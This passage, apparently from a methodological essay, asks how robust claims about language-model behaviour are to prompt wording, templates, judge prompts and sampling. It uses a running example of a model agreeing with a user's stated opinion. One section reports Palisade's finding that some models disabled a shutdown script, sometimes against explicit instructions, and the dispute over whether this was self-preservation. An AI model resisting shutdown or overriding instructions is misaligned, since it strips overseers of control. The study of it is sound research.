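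This is the best evidence that e can be small, but it concerns averages. Hua and colleagues also had one model answer 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates, and had people check the answers. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. At least one template changed the outcome on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A researcher who measures M's agreement on hundreds of decisions can hope for similar cancellation, but not one who asks about a single decision, such as whether to rent or buy a flat.

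Hua and colleagues did not vary the separator between examples, so it is unclear how much of the gaps that Su and colleagues found would remain with a different scoring method. The questions Hua and colleagues used also have correct answers, whereas a question such as whether to rent a flat usually does not.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

Using a model as the judge adds another prompt, and someone has to choose its wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took existing judge prompts and wrote four paraphrases of each. For example, in one version the judge is asked whether a reply is "understandable", and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models judged the same material under all five wordings, at a temperature close to zero.

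The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Running an identical prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average was 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task, although its text also gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges were most consistent (0.69) when deciding whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, and among the least consistent (0.26) when rating the overall quality of a line of dialogue.

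Frequent disagreements about individual replies may cancel out and leave an average unchanged, but they can also shrink the measured effect. Suppose M's replies favour renting 52% of the time with a stated opinion and 40% without one, and that replies which also mention the advantages of buying account for 22 points of the first figure and 12 of the second. A judge whose prompt leads it not to count these mixed replies as favouring renting will report 30% and 28%, and the effect will drop from 12 points to 2.

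Temperature also affects how consistent a judge is. When Subasic and colleagues repeated an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39. Running the judge at that setting reduced agreement about as much as rewording the prompt did.

### 262 rewritten prompts

Unlike these studies, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model makes a particular kind of choice, which is closer to the claim about M. Its prompts describe a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model has to say which it would deal with first, and the researchers count how often it picks the dog.

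To check whether wording affected the results, researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 prompts once. Two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, which left 262. Four models then answered each rewritten prompt four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the person or animal 3.0 points less often than with the original wording, GLM 5.3 Flash 2.1 points more often, and Kimi K3 1.1 points less often. The fourth, Jev 1.13, which picks from fixed options instead of writing text, did so 5.6 points less often. None of these shifts was statistically reliable, since all four 95% confidence intervals include zero.

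Paraphrasing may still have an effect. The interval for GLM 5.3 Flash runs from −4.8 to +9.1 points, and the one for Jev from −22.3 to +9.8. If the true change were 9 points for GLM, this experiment could easily have missed it. The design also averages over 262 rewrites. If half of them raised the rate by 15 points and half lowered it by 15, the average would not change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that paraphrasing does not shift the rate consistently in one direction for these models, but it does not show how much a single rewording could change it. Li and colleagues say that their result does not rule out effects of arbitrary rewording.

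The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, which customers can set in many current models, can affect the same behaviour far more than a paraphrase does. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31.1% of replies with reasoning off and in 6.4% at the low setting. For MiniMax M3, the rate fell from 44.2% with reasoning off to 5.1% when the model could decide how much to reason. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, the rates at the two settings the researchers tried differed by less than half a point. A claim about this behaviour should therefore state the reasoning setting.

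### Repeating a prompt does not test its wording

Getting the same result from many runs of one prompt doesn't necessarily make a finding robust, as Riasat (2026) shows in *When Stability Fails*. Riasat asked three models to pick the top 20 genes from a table of statistics, using two wordings of the request and running each prompt ten times. Repeated runs of one prompt gave nearly identical lists.

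The two wordings could produce very different lists. Riasat measured overlap as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. For lists of 20 genes, 0.74 means about 17 shared genes and 0.08 means about 3. Claude's perfect overlap does not mean its answers were good. In a separate test on the same table, it listed 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

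The Gemini result may partly reflect a real difference in what the prompts asked for, since Riasat notes that one wording puts more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size. Still, ten matching runs of either prompt would not have shown that the other prompt gives a different result. Similarly, more replies from M to one wording shrink the margin of error at u0 but give no information about e.

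### Levels and rankings

Rewording a prompt can change every model's score without changing the models' ranking. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) measured both in *AlienBench*, which asks models to describe a creature from another planet. A panel of three other models counts how many of ten features, such as how the creature moves or reproduces, differ in kind from those of animals on Earth. Ten models answered five rewordings of the basic prompt, ten times each.

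A model's score typically changed by 1.21 points out of 10 from one wording of the prompt to another. Part of that change is chance, because ten descriptions are a small sample. Based on how much descriptions for the same prompt varied, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about half a point, so the wording seems to have a real effect. For comparison, the ten models' scores on the original prompt ranged from 2.16 to 6.88.

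The ranking of the models was steadier but still changed with the wording. The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most pairs of wordings agreed more closely than random orders would, but only 2 of 30 comparisons reached 0.9, the standard the researchers had set in advance. They advise against comparing scores or rankings from different wordings.

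Other tests also give mixed results on whether rankings hold. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place by changing the separator. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings of four open models across templates. When a model judged the answers, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. With four models, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

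A ranking stays the same when all scores move by the same amount, just as M's effect stays the same when both of its rates move equally. AlienBench's results suggest that comparisons change less than levels do. They also suggest that some of the change is interaction, meaning that rewording affects some models more than others, because the ranking did not stay entirely the same.

### How large e might be

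These results rule out the no-effect assumption as a general rule about language models. That leaves the small-effect assumption, under which M's 12-point effect is certain to stay positive only if e is below 6.

Hua and colleagues' figures suggest an e of 1 to 3 points for most models when the measure is average accuracy on questions with clear answers, answers are scored by meaning, and only the template changes. Hardware and batch size seem to add a point or two on tests with several hundred questions. Together, these variations would be too small to cancel an effect of 12 points.

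For behaviours without a correct answer, e is probably larger. Li and colleagues measured average changes of 1 to 6 points, but their data are consistent with changes as large as 9 points in a model that writes text and 22 in Jev. AlienBench's typical change of 1.21 points out of 10 means that the share of features that differ from Earth's changed by 12 percentage points, some of it due to chance. Separators require a still larger e. Whichever separator belongs to u0, switching to at least one of the others must change the result by at least half the gap between the highest and lowest results, so e must be at least 9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly 23 for GPT-4o. The reasoning setting would raise e to 25 points or more for some models.

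The researcher can lower e by moving the factors that change the result most from u to z. A claim about M should name the reasoning setting, the exact prompt of any judge and, if the test prompts contain examples, the separator. Su and colleagues found that telling the model which separator the prompt used raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. With those factors listed, an e below 6 is plausible for averages over many prompts, but there is little reason to expect it for a single prompt.

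These experiments provide no estimate of e for how often models refuse requests, what they do as agents over many steps, or how much they defer to a user's opinion. They also mostly measured single rates, whereas the claim about M concerns a difference between two rates. The closest evidence about such a difference is the interaction in Parikh's data, where rewording the neutral question shifted an effect by 32 points.

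## Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

A comparative claim about M stays true when an unlisted factor changes both rates by the same amount. Suppose that with a particular wording, M favours renting in 10% of its replies when the user gives no opinion and in 22% when the user says "I think I should rent". Suppose also that a formal tone raises both rates by 20 points, to 30% and 42%. Tone then has a larger effect on M than the opinion does, but the opinion still adds 12 points.

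A bounded-disturbance claim fails if it leaves tone off its list. The no-effect assumption is false, and the small-effect assumption needs an e of at least 20, so the guaranteed effect, d − 2e, is at most −28 points. The comparative reading only requires the tone to be the same in both prompts. The researcher doesn't need to know that tone matters or whether the test prompts had a typical tone.

Language models are well suited to such comparisons. A researcher can copy a whole conversation with M, insert one sentence into the copy and run both versions thousands of times, whereas a doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. The two versions are otherwise identical, even in details that nobody has noticed. Alternating between the versions also evens out differences in hardware and batch size.

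### No interaction, rather than no effect

Now suppose M has a system prompt with an instruction to be candid, and M then favours renting in 15% of its replies with or without the opinion. The system prompt is the same on both sides of the comparison, as the comparative reading requires, but the opinion has no effect. If the claim covers this context, it is false there.

For the effect to be the same whatever the unlisted factors are, we need

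Y(1, z, u) − Y(0, z, u) = d(z) for every u.

Let b(z, u) stand for Y(0, z, u), the rate without an opinion. The condition then becomes

Y(x, z, u) = b(z, u) + d(z) · x.

A comparative claim still holds if unlisted factors change the baseline b, because b cancels in the subtraction, but those factors must leave the difference d unchanged. The formal tone did so, raising b from 10% to 30% while d stayed at 12 points, whereas the request for candour reduced d to zero. The claim therefore requires only that unlisted factors do not interact with the opinion, not that they have no effect.

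Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. The odds of favouring renting are the share of replies that do so divided by the share that do not. In the example, the opinion adds 12 percentage points in both tones, but it multiplies the odds by about 2.5 in the ordinary tone and about 1.7 in the formal one. Tone and opinion therefore interact in odds but not in percentage points. Neither scale is right for every purpose, and a claim has to specify which one it uses. Effects in percentage points are also limited because a share cannot exceed 100%, so an opinion cannot add 12 points if M already favours renting in 95% of replies.

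According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz's theorem states that a comparative law holds at all values of the other causes if and only if there is no interaction, in his technical sense. In classical physics, for example, increasing one of the forces on an object increases its acceleration, whatever its mass and whatever the other forces.

Only the direction of the change is constant in that example. One extra newton adds 1 metre per second squared to the acceleration of a 1-kilogram object, but only half as much for a 2-kilogram object. Similarly, if the size of the effect varied between contexts, "a stated opinion raises M's agreement" could still be true in all of them, but "a stated opinion raises M's agreement by 12 points" could not.

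A comparative law needs an exclusive clause when some other factor can remove or reverse the effect. The encyclopedia's example is that more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, which is true only under psychologically normal conditions. The clause for M might exclude requests for candour. The researcher must then list disturbances again, but the list is shorter because it can leave out tone and anything else that moves both rates equally.

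### Interventions and randomisation

The comparison also depends on how x changes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses the example of a barometer. Air pressure causes storms and also moves the barometer's needle, so low readings and storms go together. To test whether the reading itself causes storms, someone could choose a high or low reading at random and nail the needle there. The reading would no longer follow the air pressure, and its correlation with storms would disappear.

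Logs of M's conversations show what happened when nobody controlled which users stated an opinion. Users who state one may also write longer messages or have a stored profile, so comparing them with other users would mix the effect of the opinion with the effects of those differences.

Woodward calls the kind of change that avoids this problem an intervention. An intervention on X must be the only reason X changes, and under the hypothesis being tested, this change in X must alter the outcome Y. The intervention can affect Y only through X, and it must be uncorrelated with other causes of Y, except those on the causal path from the intervention through X to Y.

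A drug trial shows why these conditions matter. If the treated patients are healthier to begin with, treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery. If patients learn which group they are in, hope may help some of them recover, and the experimenter has then affected recovery other than through the drug. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is also a cause of recovery, but it does not bias the trial because it is part of how the drug works.

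Randomisation separates the opinion's effect from the effects of correlated causes. A script could take 2,000 conversations with M and insert the opinion into a random half. The two halves would then differ only by chance in every factor that the opinion doesn't influence. The researcher doesn't need to know which of those factors matter, so this method doesn't need the list that a bounded-disturbance claim requires.

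The result applies most directly to the collection the conversations came from. If the average effect in that collection is zero, the effect cannot be positive in every context in it. But if the average is positive, the effect can still be zero or negative in some of them.

Randomisation cannot remove side effects of the change itself. In the encyclopedia's example, a new teaching method outperforms an old one in a randomised trial, but only because trying something new motivates the teachers. Similarly, adding an opinion to a prompt might change M's replies for a reason unrelated to the opinion.

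### Invariance as a matter of degree

Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions, and he argues that scientists can use such a relationship in explanations even if it has exceptions outside that range. Invariance therefore comes in degrees. In the version he developed with Christopher Hitchcock, the relationship must at minimum hold for two values of X, at least one of them set by an intervention. For M, x has only two values, so a properly run test at u0 is enough to show whether the relationship meets this minimum, whatever happens under other system prompts.

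A causal connection can depend entirely on a background condition. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a woman whose genes are connected with her literacy only because her society is racist. If M's tendency to agree depended in the same way on one line of a system prompt, a measurement made with that line in place would be correct but of little use to anyone who planned to remove the line.

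The background conditions worth testing depend on the purpose. According to Woodward, economists expect their generalisations about rational choice to survive changes in prices, incentives and information. It doesn't trouble them that brain surgery could make a selfish person act unselfishly, because such cases are rare. Likewise, the company that runs M can ignore prompts that no customer will send, but not a system prompt it uses every day.

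Lange objects that this standard is too weak to separate laws from accidents. That matters less for M, which doesn't need to be a law of nature. The more practical drawback is that invariance has no single measure. One claim may hold in more tones and another under more system prompts, so the researcher has to report the range in words, for example "at least 10 points under four of the five system prompts and about zero under the fifth". This describes only the tested contexts. To extend it to others, the researcher must still assume that nothing in them interacts with the opinion.

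### One edit changes several things

Woodward's requirement that an intervention act only through X is hard to meet in a text. Adding "I think I should rent" gives M the user's opinion, but it also makes the prompt longer, repeats the word "rent", puts it before "buy" and makes the tone more personal. Holding all the other words fixed doesn't separate these changes, because the same edit makes them all.

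According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a prompt can also change the standard the model uses to judge a case, which information stands out, and how the model interprets its task. If the prompt includes an opinion, for example, M might treat a request for advice as a request to comment on a plan.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in terms of causal inference. A factor such as a patient's gender can only enter a prompt through particular words, and a researcher can choose them in many ways, such as writing "gender: female" or changing every "he" to "she". If these versions have different effects, there is no single "effect of gender". The effect of a specific change in wording is still well defined, so "adding this sentence raised M's agreement by 12 points" can be true even if it is unclear what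 follows about opinions in general. Parikh's announced decision and "right?" were two ways of stating a preference, and their effects had opposite signs.

Yang and colleagues show how misleading a single edit can be. They swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, so the first result does not by itself establish gender bias.

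The 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). That p-value corresponds to a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gender effect 3 points above the rewording baseline is still possible. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The rewording baseline therefore explains nearly all of the apparent gender effect in the small model and most of it in the large one.

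### How the paraphrase baseline works

Yang and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. They make the edit of interest to an original prompt p, which gives p′. They then count the tokens that differ and have GPT-5.2 paraphrase p so that about the same share of tokens changes, which gives p″. In one prompt, for example, swapping the patient's gender changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

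The model then answers all three prompts, and the researchers measure how far each edit moved its answer. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changes. It misses smaller movements, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers them. With P and Q as the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit, and R as their average, it is

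JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/R) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/R),

where the sums run over the answers. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02.

For each prompt i, the researchers subtract the movement caused by the paraphrase from the movement caused by the edit:

Δᵢ = JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

Here p stands for the model's answer probabilities on that prompt. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average Δ is greater than zero. The flip rate is a single number for the whole set, so the researchers instead draw 1,000 random resamples of the prompts and count how often the edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's. They also lower the significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

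An edit needs to be compared with a paraphrase of similar size, because models react more to larger changes. Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers on whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing an edit with a much larger paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing it with a much smaller one would suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

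The test passed two checks. In the first, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the patient was male. The model's flip rate was 84 points higher than after a paraphrase, so the test can detect a large effect. In the second, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046), so the test rarely shows an effect where there should be none.

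### What the test found

Yang and colleagues applied the test to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions whose makers had concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence doctors. The models had to decide three things about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. One edit swapped the patient's gender, another removed it, a third added expressions of uncertainty, and a fourth added colourful language such as exclamations. Four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two Llama models make 120 tests.

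Only five results were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. They cover only two of the three questions, because several measures picked up the same change. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Neither gender edit produced a significant result on any question in either model.

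Another experiment shows that a small effect can pass the test. In Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, the researchers selected professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each text and asked two Qwen models for the person's profession. To find the direction of the effect they fitted

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is now the difference between the gender-swapped text and the paraphrase in the log odds of "professor", dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. Over 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 in both models. For a biography at even odds, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

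Very few biographies were near even odds, so swapping the gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was consistent but seldom decided the answer. The flip rate alone might not have revealed it, and the flip-rate test did fail to detect the bias in the smaller model on a separate set of 1,724 biographies.

The flip rate also ignores direction, which matters for a claim like the one about M. Suppose a paraphrase changes 7% of M's replies from buying to renting and another 7% from renting to buying, while an opinion changes 14% from buying to renting and none the other way. Both edits have a flip rate of 14%, but only the opinion changes how often M favours renting. Equal flip rates on the medical questions therefore don't rule out a consistent shift in one direction.

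The same caution applies to the team's analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people that Anthropic had used to look for discrimination in Claude 2.0. In Llama-3.1-70B, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age was significant against the paraphrase baseline. The race edit moved answers about as far as a paraphrase did, but the researchers did not use the directional test here, so the edit may still have moved answers more consistently in one direction.

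To test whether M's answers move towards the user's opinion, the researcher can add a third version of the prompt that includes "I think I should buy". If M favours renting in 40% of replies when the user gives no opinion, 52% when the user leans towards renting and 28% when the user leans towards buying, each opinion shifts the rate by 12 points in its own direction. The two opinions differ in one word, so the longer prompt and the personal tone cannot explain the 24-point gap between them. M might still be reacting to the repeated word rather than the opinion, and testing a neutral sentence that contains "rent" would help to check this.

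### Which baseline to choose

The result can change with the baseline. Besides a paraphrase, Yang and colleagues used a second baseline, which put an irrelevant sentence before the patient's description: "A family member came with me to the appointment." In the smaller Llama model, the share of answers on managing at home that flipped was 26 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the irrelevant sentence, and 17 points higher than with the paraphrase. In the larger model, the differences were 10 and 2 points. The irrelevant sentence changed far fewer tokens than the colourful rewrite, which probably explains much of the gap between the baselines. Gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

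Resampling the unchanged prompt gives a less strict baseline than paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed from the original by more than repeated sampling would explain, including the gender swap on two questions in the larger model. Only 2 of the 14 also differed significantly from the paraphrase. The two methods use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

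A paraphrase can also be too strict a baseline. In a medical text, "fairly intense" and "somewhat intense" may mean slightly different things to a doctor, and any change of meaning makes the baseline larger and a real effect harder to detect. For long edits, the baseline is too lenient. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases matched its size, and the rest were too small. This makes it easier to find that the edit matters, so the positive result for colourful language is less secure than the null result for gender.

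Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a result below the threshold shows only that an edit is indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it has no effect. With 100 patients, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

The right baseline depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether changing the gender on a record could change a diagnosis, the 14.9% is the relevant figure, even if other edits change diagnoses as often. The paraphrase baseline is needed to support the claim that the model is sensitive to gender in particular. For M, repeated sampling is enough to show that a sentence changes the replies, but attributing the change to the opinion requires a comparison with other sentences.

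That comparison also assumes that the effect of an extra sentence and the effect of an opinion don't interact. Suppose a neutral sentence of the same length raises M's rate of favouring renting by 5 points. The researcher might subtract this from the 12 points and attribute the remaining 7 to the opinion, but this is correct only if the two effects add.

### What a model infers from an edit

Editing a prompt can also change what a model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention. Gui and Toubia (2025) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, using GPT-4o-mini and 40 grocery products. They set each product's price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked the model to fill in details about the situation. As the stated price rose, so did the model's figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product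 and the number of days until the product expired.

These guesses are sensible, because a high price in a real shop often means that other prices are high too. But the researchers wanted to know what would happen if only the price changed. When they asked the model to answer as a customer deciding whether to buy, purchases first rose with the price and then fell. Among 991 people who answered a similar survey, purchases fell as the price rose.

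Gui and Toubia explain the difference with the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | do(D)) is the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price to D, and P(Y | D) is the probability when the price happens to be D. The prompt "the product is priced at $4.99" could refer to either probability. A model trained mostly on descriptions of ordinary life may estimate the second when the researcher intended the first.

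The obvious remedy is to state the other prices, but when the researchers tried this with Coca-Cola, mentioning the competitor made it too important. With the competing price fixed, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if its price was no higher than the competitor's and otherwise did not. Real shoppers wouldn't all switch at the same point, because they are less attentive and care about more than price. In another test, the researchers added details about the simulated customers step by step, from 14 variables to 30. The error fell at first and then rose.

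In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the price was drawn at random, and from what range. This brought predictions closer to people's choices for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. Fine-tuning on the survey helped far more, reducing the error on products left out of training to 0.13, and to 0.11 when the prompts also explained the random prices.

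Explaining the experiment helped most when the researchers added an unrelated set of Amazon purchases to the training data. The error was then 0.23 when neither the training nor the test prompts included the explanation, and 0.12 when both did. However, the prompt with the explanation also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. Gui and Toubia set out to solve the same kind of problem.

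Whether such inferences are an error depends on the claim. Gui and Toubia use the model to stand in for people, so they need its imagined shop to stay the same when the price changes. The claim about M, however, is about M's own replies. If a stated opinion leads M to infer something about the user and so agree more often, that inference is part of how the opinion affects M's replies, just as the drug's effect on the bacterium is part of how the drug works.

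If the researcher wants to call the effect sycophancy, it matters what M infers from the user's opinion. M might infer from "I think I should rent" that the user cannot afford to buy, which would make renting reasonable advice. The researcher could put the user's savings in both prompts, but M might then base its answer almost entirely on the savings. Telling M that a coin toss had determined the opinion would remove the reason for the inference, but ordinary users don't write that. A researcher who tries all three versions can at least see whether the effect depends on the inference.

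### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

A dispute about shutdown shows that conclusions can depend heavily on what an edit changes. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, but some disabled the shutdown script in some runs. One interpretation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

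Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models simply gave priority to finishing the problems. When they added an instruction that complying with a shutdown took precedence over completing the task, the rate of resistance fell to zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade reported that several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The highest rate in their experiments was 97%.

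The fall to zero is good evidence that the original result depended on the instructions, but the added sentence both clarified which instruction took priority and gave the models another, more forceful order to allow the shutdown. A model with some tendency to preserve itself might also obey a stronger order. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could instead add a sentence that repeats the request just as forcefully without ranking it above the task. If resistance still fell to zero, the clearer priority would not be needed to explain the change.

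## Claims about a population of contexts

A comparison with everything else held fixed gives the effect of a stated opinion in the contexts that a researcher tried. A population claim also covers contexts that nobody tried, provided they belong to a stated collection, such as all of M's conversations with users in a given month. If P(z, u) is the share of the collection that each context makes up, the mean effect is

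Σ P(z, u) · [Y(1, z, u) − Y(0, z, u)],

where the sum runs over all the contexts in the collection.

The researcher does not have to list the disturbing factors or assume that the unlisted ones are harmless. If 3% of the conversations have a system prompt that cancels the effect, those conversations count for 3% of the average. A mean near zero in a large random sample refutes the claim, but a single context with a negative effect does not. Hempel pointed out that the theory of magnetism does not give the frequency of disturbances. Here the researcher can estimate that frequency from a random sample of M's conversations, because disturbances turn up in the sample about as often as in the whole collection.

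### What "normally" means

Some philosophers read "other things equal" as "normally". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz takes this view of hedged laws in biology, psychology and the social sciences. On his account, "Birds normally can fly" implies that most birds can fly, which we can test by counting birds. We can also apply this reading to a comparison, as in "In most contexts, adding an opinion raises M's agreement if the rest of the context stays the same."

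McCarthy and the philosopher Ruth Millikan disputed the inference from "normally" to "most". Schurz defends it with an argument from evolution. Living things must stay close to certain states to survive, and selection has given them mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. These mechanisms sometimes fail, but a system that was usually outside its normal state would have died out. Schurz extends the argument to cultural evolution and its products, so it also covers claims like "Turning the ignition key normally turns on the engine."

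Training a model resembles selection in some ways, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights towards outputs that score better, and developers discard versions that do badly. A claim such as "M normally answers in the language of the question" therefore has some support of the kind Schurz describes, since a company would be unlikely to release a model that usually failed to do this. The claim about agreement has less support because, unless training rewarded agreement with users, nobody would have discarded M for failing to agree more often when a user stated an opinion.

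M also lacks the self-regulation that Schurz's argument relies on. A bird corrects its flight after a gust, but M has no known mechanism that restores its usual rate of agreement after a rewording lowers it. Developers do want correct answers, but even these were not stable when Su and colleagues changed the separator between examples. So the argument from selection does not establish that the effect is positive in most contexts, and a researcher has to measure how often it is positive.

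Wolfgang Spohn instead applies "normal" to the background conditions, so that a law holds under the conditions that are usual in the small region of space and time where people live. Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, provided it is well made and nobody overstretches it. What counts as normal depends on what the person who believes the law expects, and Spohn ranks possible situations by how exceptional they are to that person. For M, rank 0 might contain ordinary chats, in which a stated opinion raises agreement. Rank 1 might contain chats with a request for candour, which removes the effect, and rank 2 might contain chats in which a later instruction cancels that request and restores the effect.

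This is a plausible description of how people hold a rule of thumb about M, but it gives others little to test. The encyclopedia notes that there may be no informative way to state the normal conditions. Two researchers could both believe the claim about M while thinking of quite different conversations. A population claim requires a collection of conversations that both researchers can sample from.

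### The fixed-effect fallacy

Researchers often test a few wordings and draw a conclusion about all of them. Coleman in 1964 and Clark in 1973 criticised the same mistake in psychology. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Coleman's thought experiment. Suppose people perform some task, such as typing, equally well with nouns and verbs. One psychologist picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both have good evidence about the words they chose, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

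Suppose typing time varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and each psychologist uses 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Chance differences between the chosen words will then typically put the two averages about 30 milliseconds apart. Testing more people measures that gap more precisely but does not shrink it.

Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call a factor fixed when the tested values are the only ones of interest, and random when they are a sample from a larger set. The psychologists sampled their words but calculated the margin of error as if those words were the only ones of interest.

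Ball and colleagues applied this criticism to claims about GPT-4. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in random lists of "mango" and "peach", with 500 trials for each condition. For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. With the question first and the words changed to "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%.

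The usual 95% margin of error on the 48.2% is 4.4 points. Ball and colleagues point out that this is only a lower bound on the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counts. It accounts for chance variation in which lists were drawn, but not for the choice of wording or of words to count. Two wordings are too few to estimate how much results vary across wordings in general. The figures also describe a model that OpenAI released in 2023.

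### Five wordings or fifty

A simple model separates these sources of error. Suppose a researcher measures M's effect with wording w in scenario s, where a scenario is the decision that the user faces, such as whether to rent or buy a flat. Then

measured effect = μ + a(w) + b(s) + sampling error.

Here μ is the mean effect over the population, a(w) is the amount by which wording w raises or lowers the effect, and b(s) is the corresponding amount for scenario s. Both a(w) and b(s) average zero over the population. The sampling error comes from random variation in individual replies.

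Suppose the researcher draws W wordings and S scenarios at random and collects N replies with the opinion and N without it. The variance of the estimated mean is then

σ_w²/W + σ_s²/S + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/N,

where σ_w and σ_s are the standard deviations of the wording and scenario terms, and p₁ and p₀ are the rates of agreement with and without the opinion. This version assumes that wordings and scenarios do not interact. Only the last term shrinks when the researcher collects more replies to the same prompts.

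Take a population with a single scenario, so that the scenario term drops out. Let M favour renting in 26% of replies with the opinion and 14% without it, which puts both rates near 20%, and let the effect vary by 10 points (standard deviation) across wordings. With 5,000 runs per arm, meaning 5,000 replies with the opinion and 5,000 without, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.8 points. The total depends on how the researcher divides the runs:

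- 5 wordings with 1,000 runs each: √(10²/5 + 0.8²) ≈ 4.5 points
- 50 wordings with 100 runs each: √(10²/50 + 0.8²) ≈ 1.6 points

Both designs use the same number of replies, so a researcher who pools the replies and ignores the wordings will report 0.8 points either way. With five wordings, a 95% interval based on that figure would contain the true mean only about 27% of the time. Collecting more replies to the same five wordings would make the interval contain the true mean even less often, because it would narrow around the average for those five.

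The researcher can calculate the effect for each wording separately and treat the results as the data points, without knowing in advance how much wordings vary. With only five data points, the 95% margin is 2.8 standard errors instead of about 2. That is 12.6 points, so an effect of 12 points would not be distinguishable from zero. With 50 wordings, the margin is about 3.3 points.

Fifty wordings of one question cover only one scenario. Suppose the effect also varies between decisions, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If all 50 wordings concern renting a flat, the standard error for decisions in general is about 8.2 points. If each wording concerns a different decision, it falls to about 2 points with the same number of replies.

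Treating a factor as fixed is correct when the tested values make up the whole population. The company that runs M uses only five system prompts, so an average over those five doesn't need to account for uncertainty about untested prompts.

### Measuring how much contexts vary

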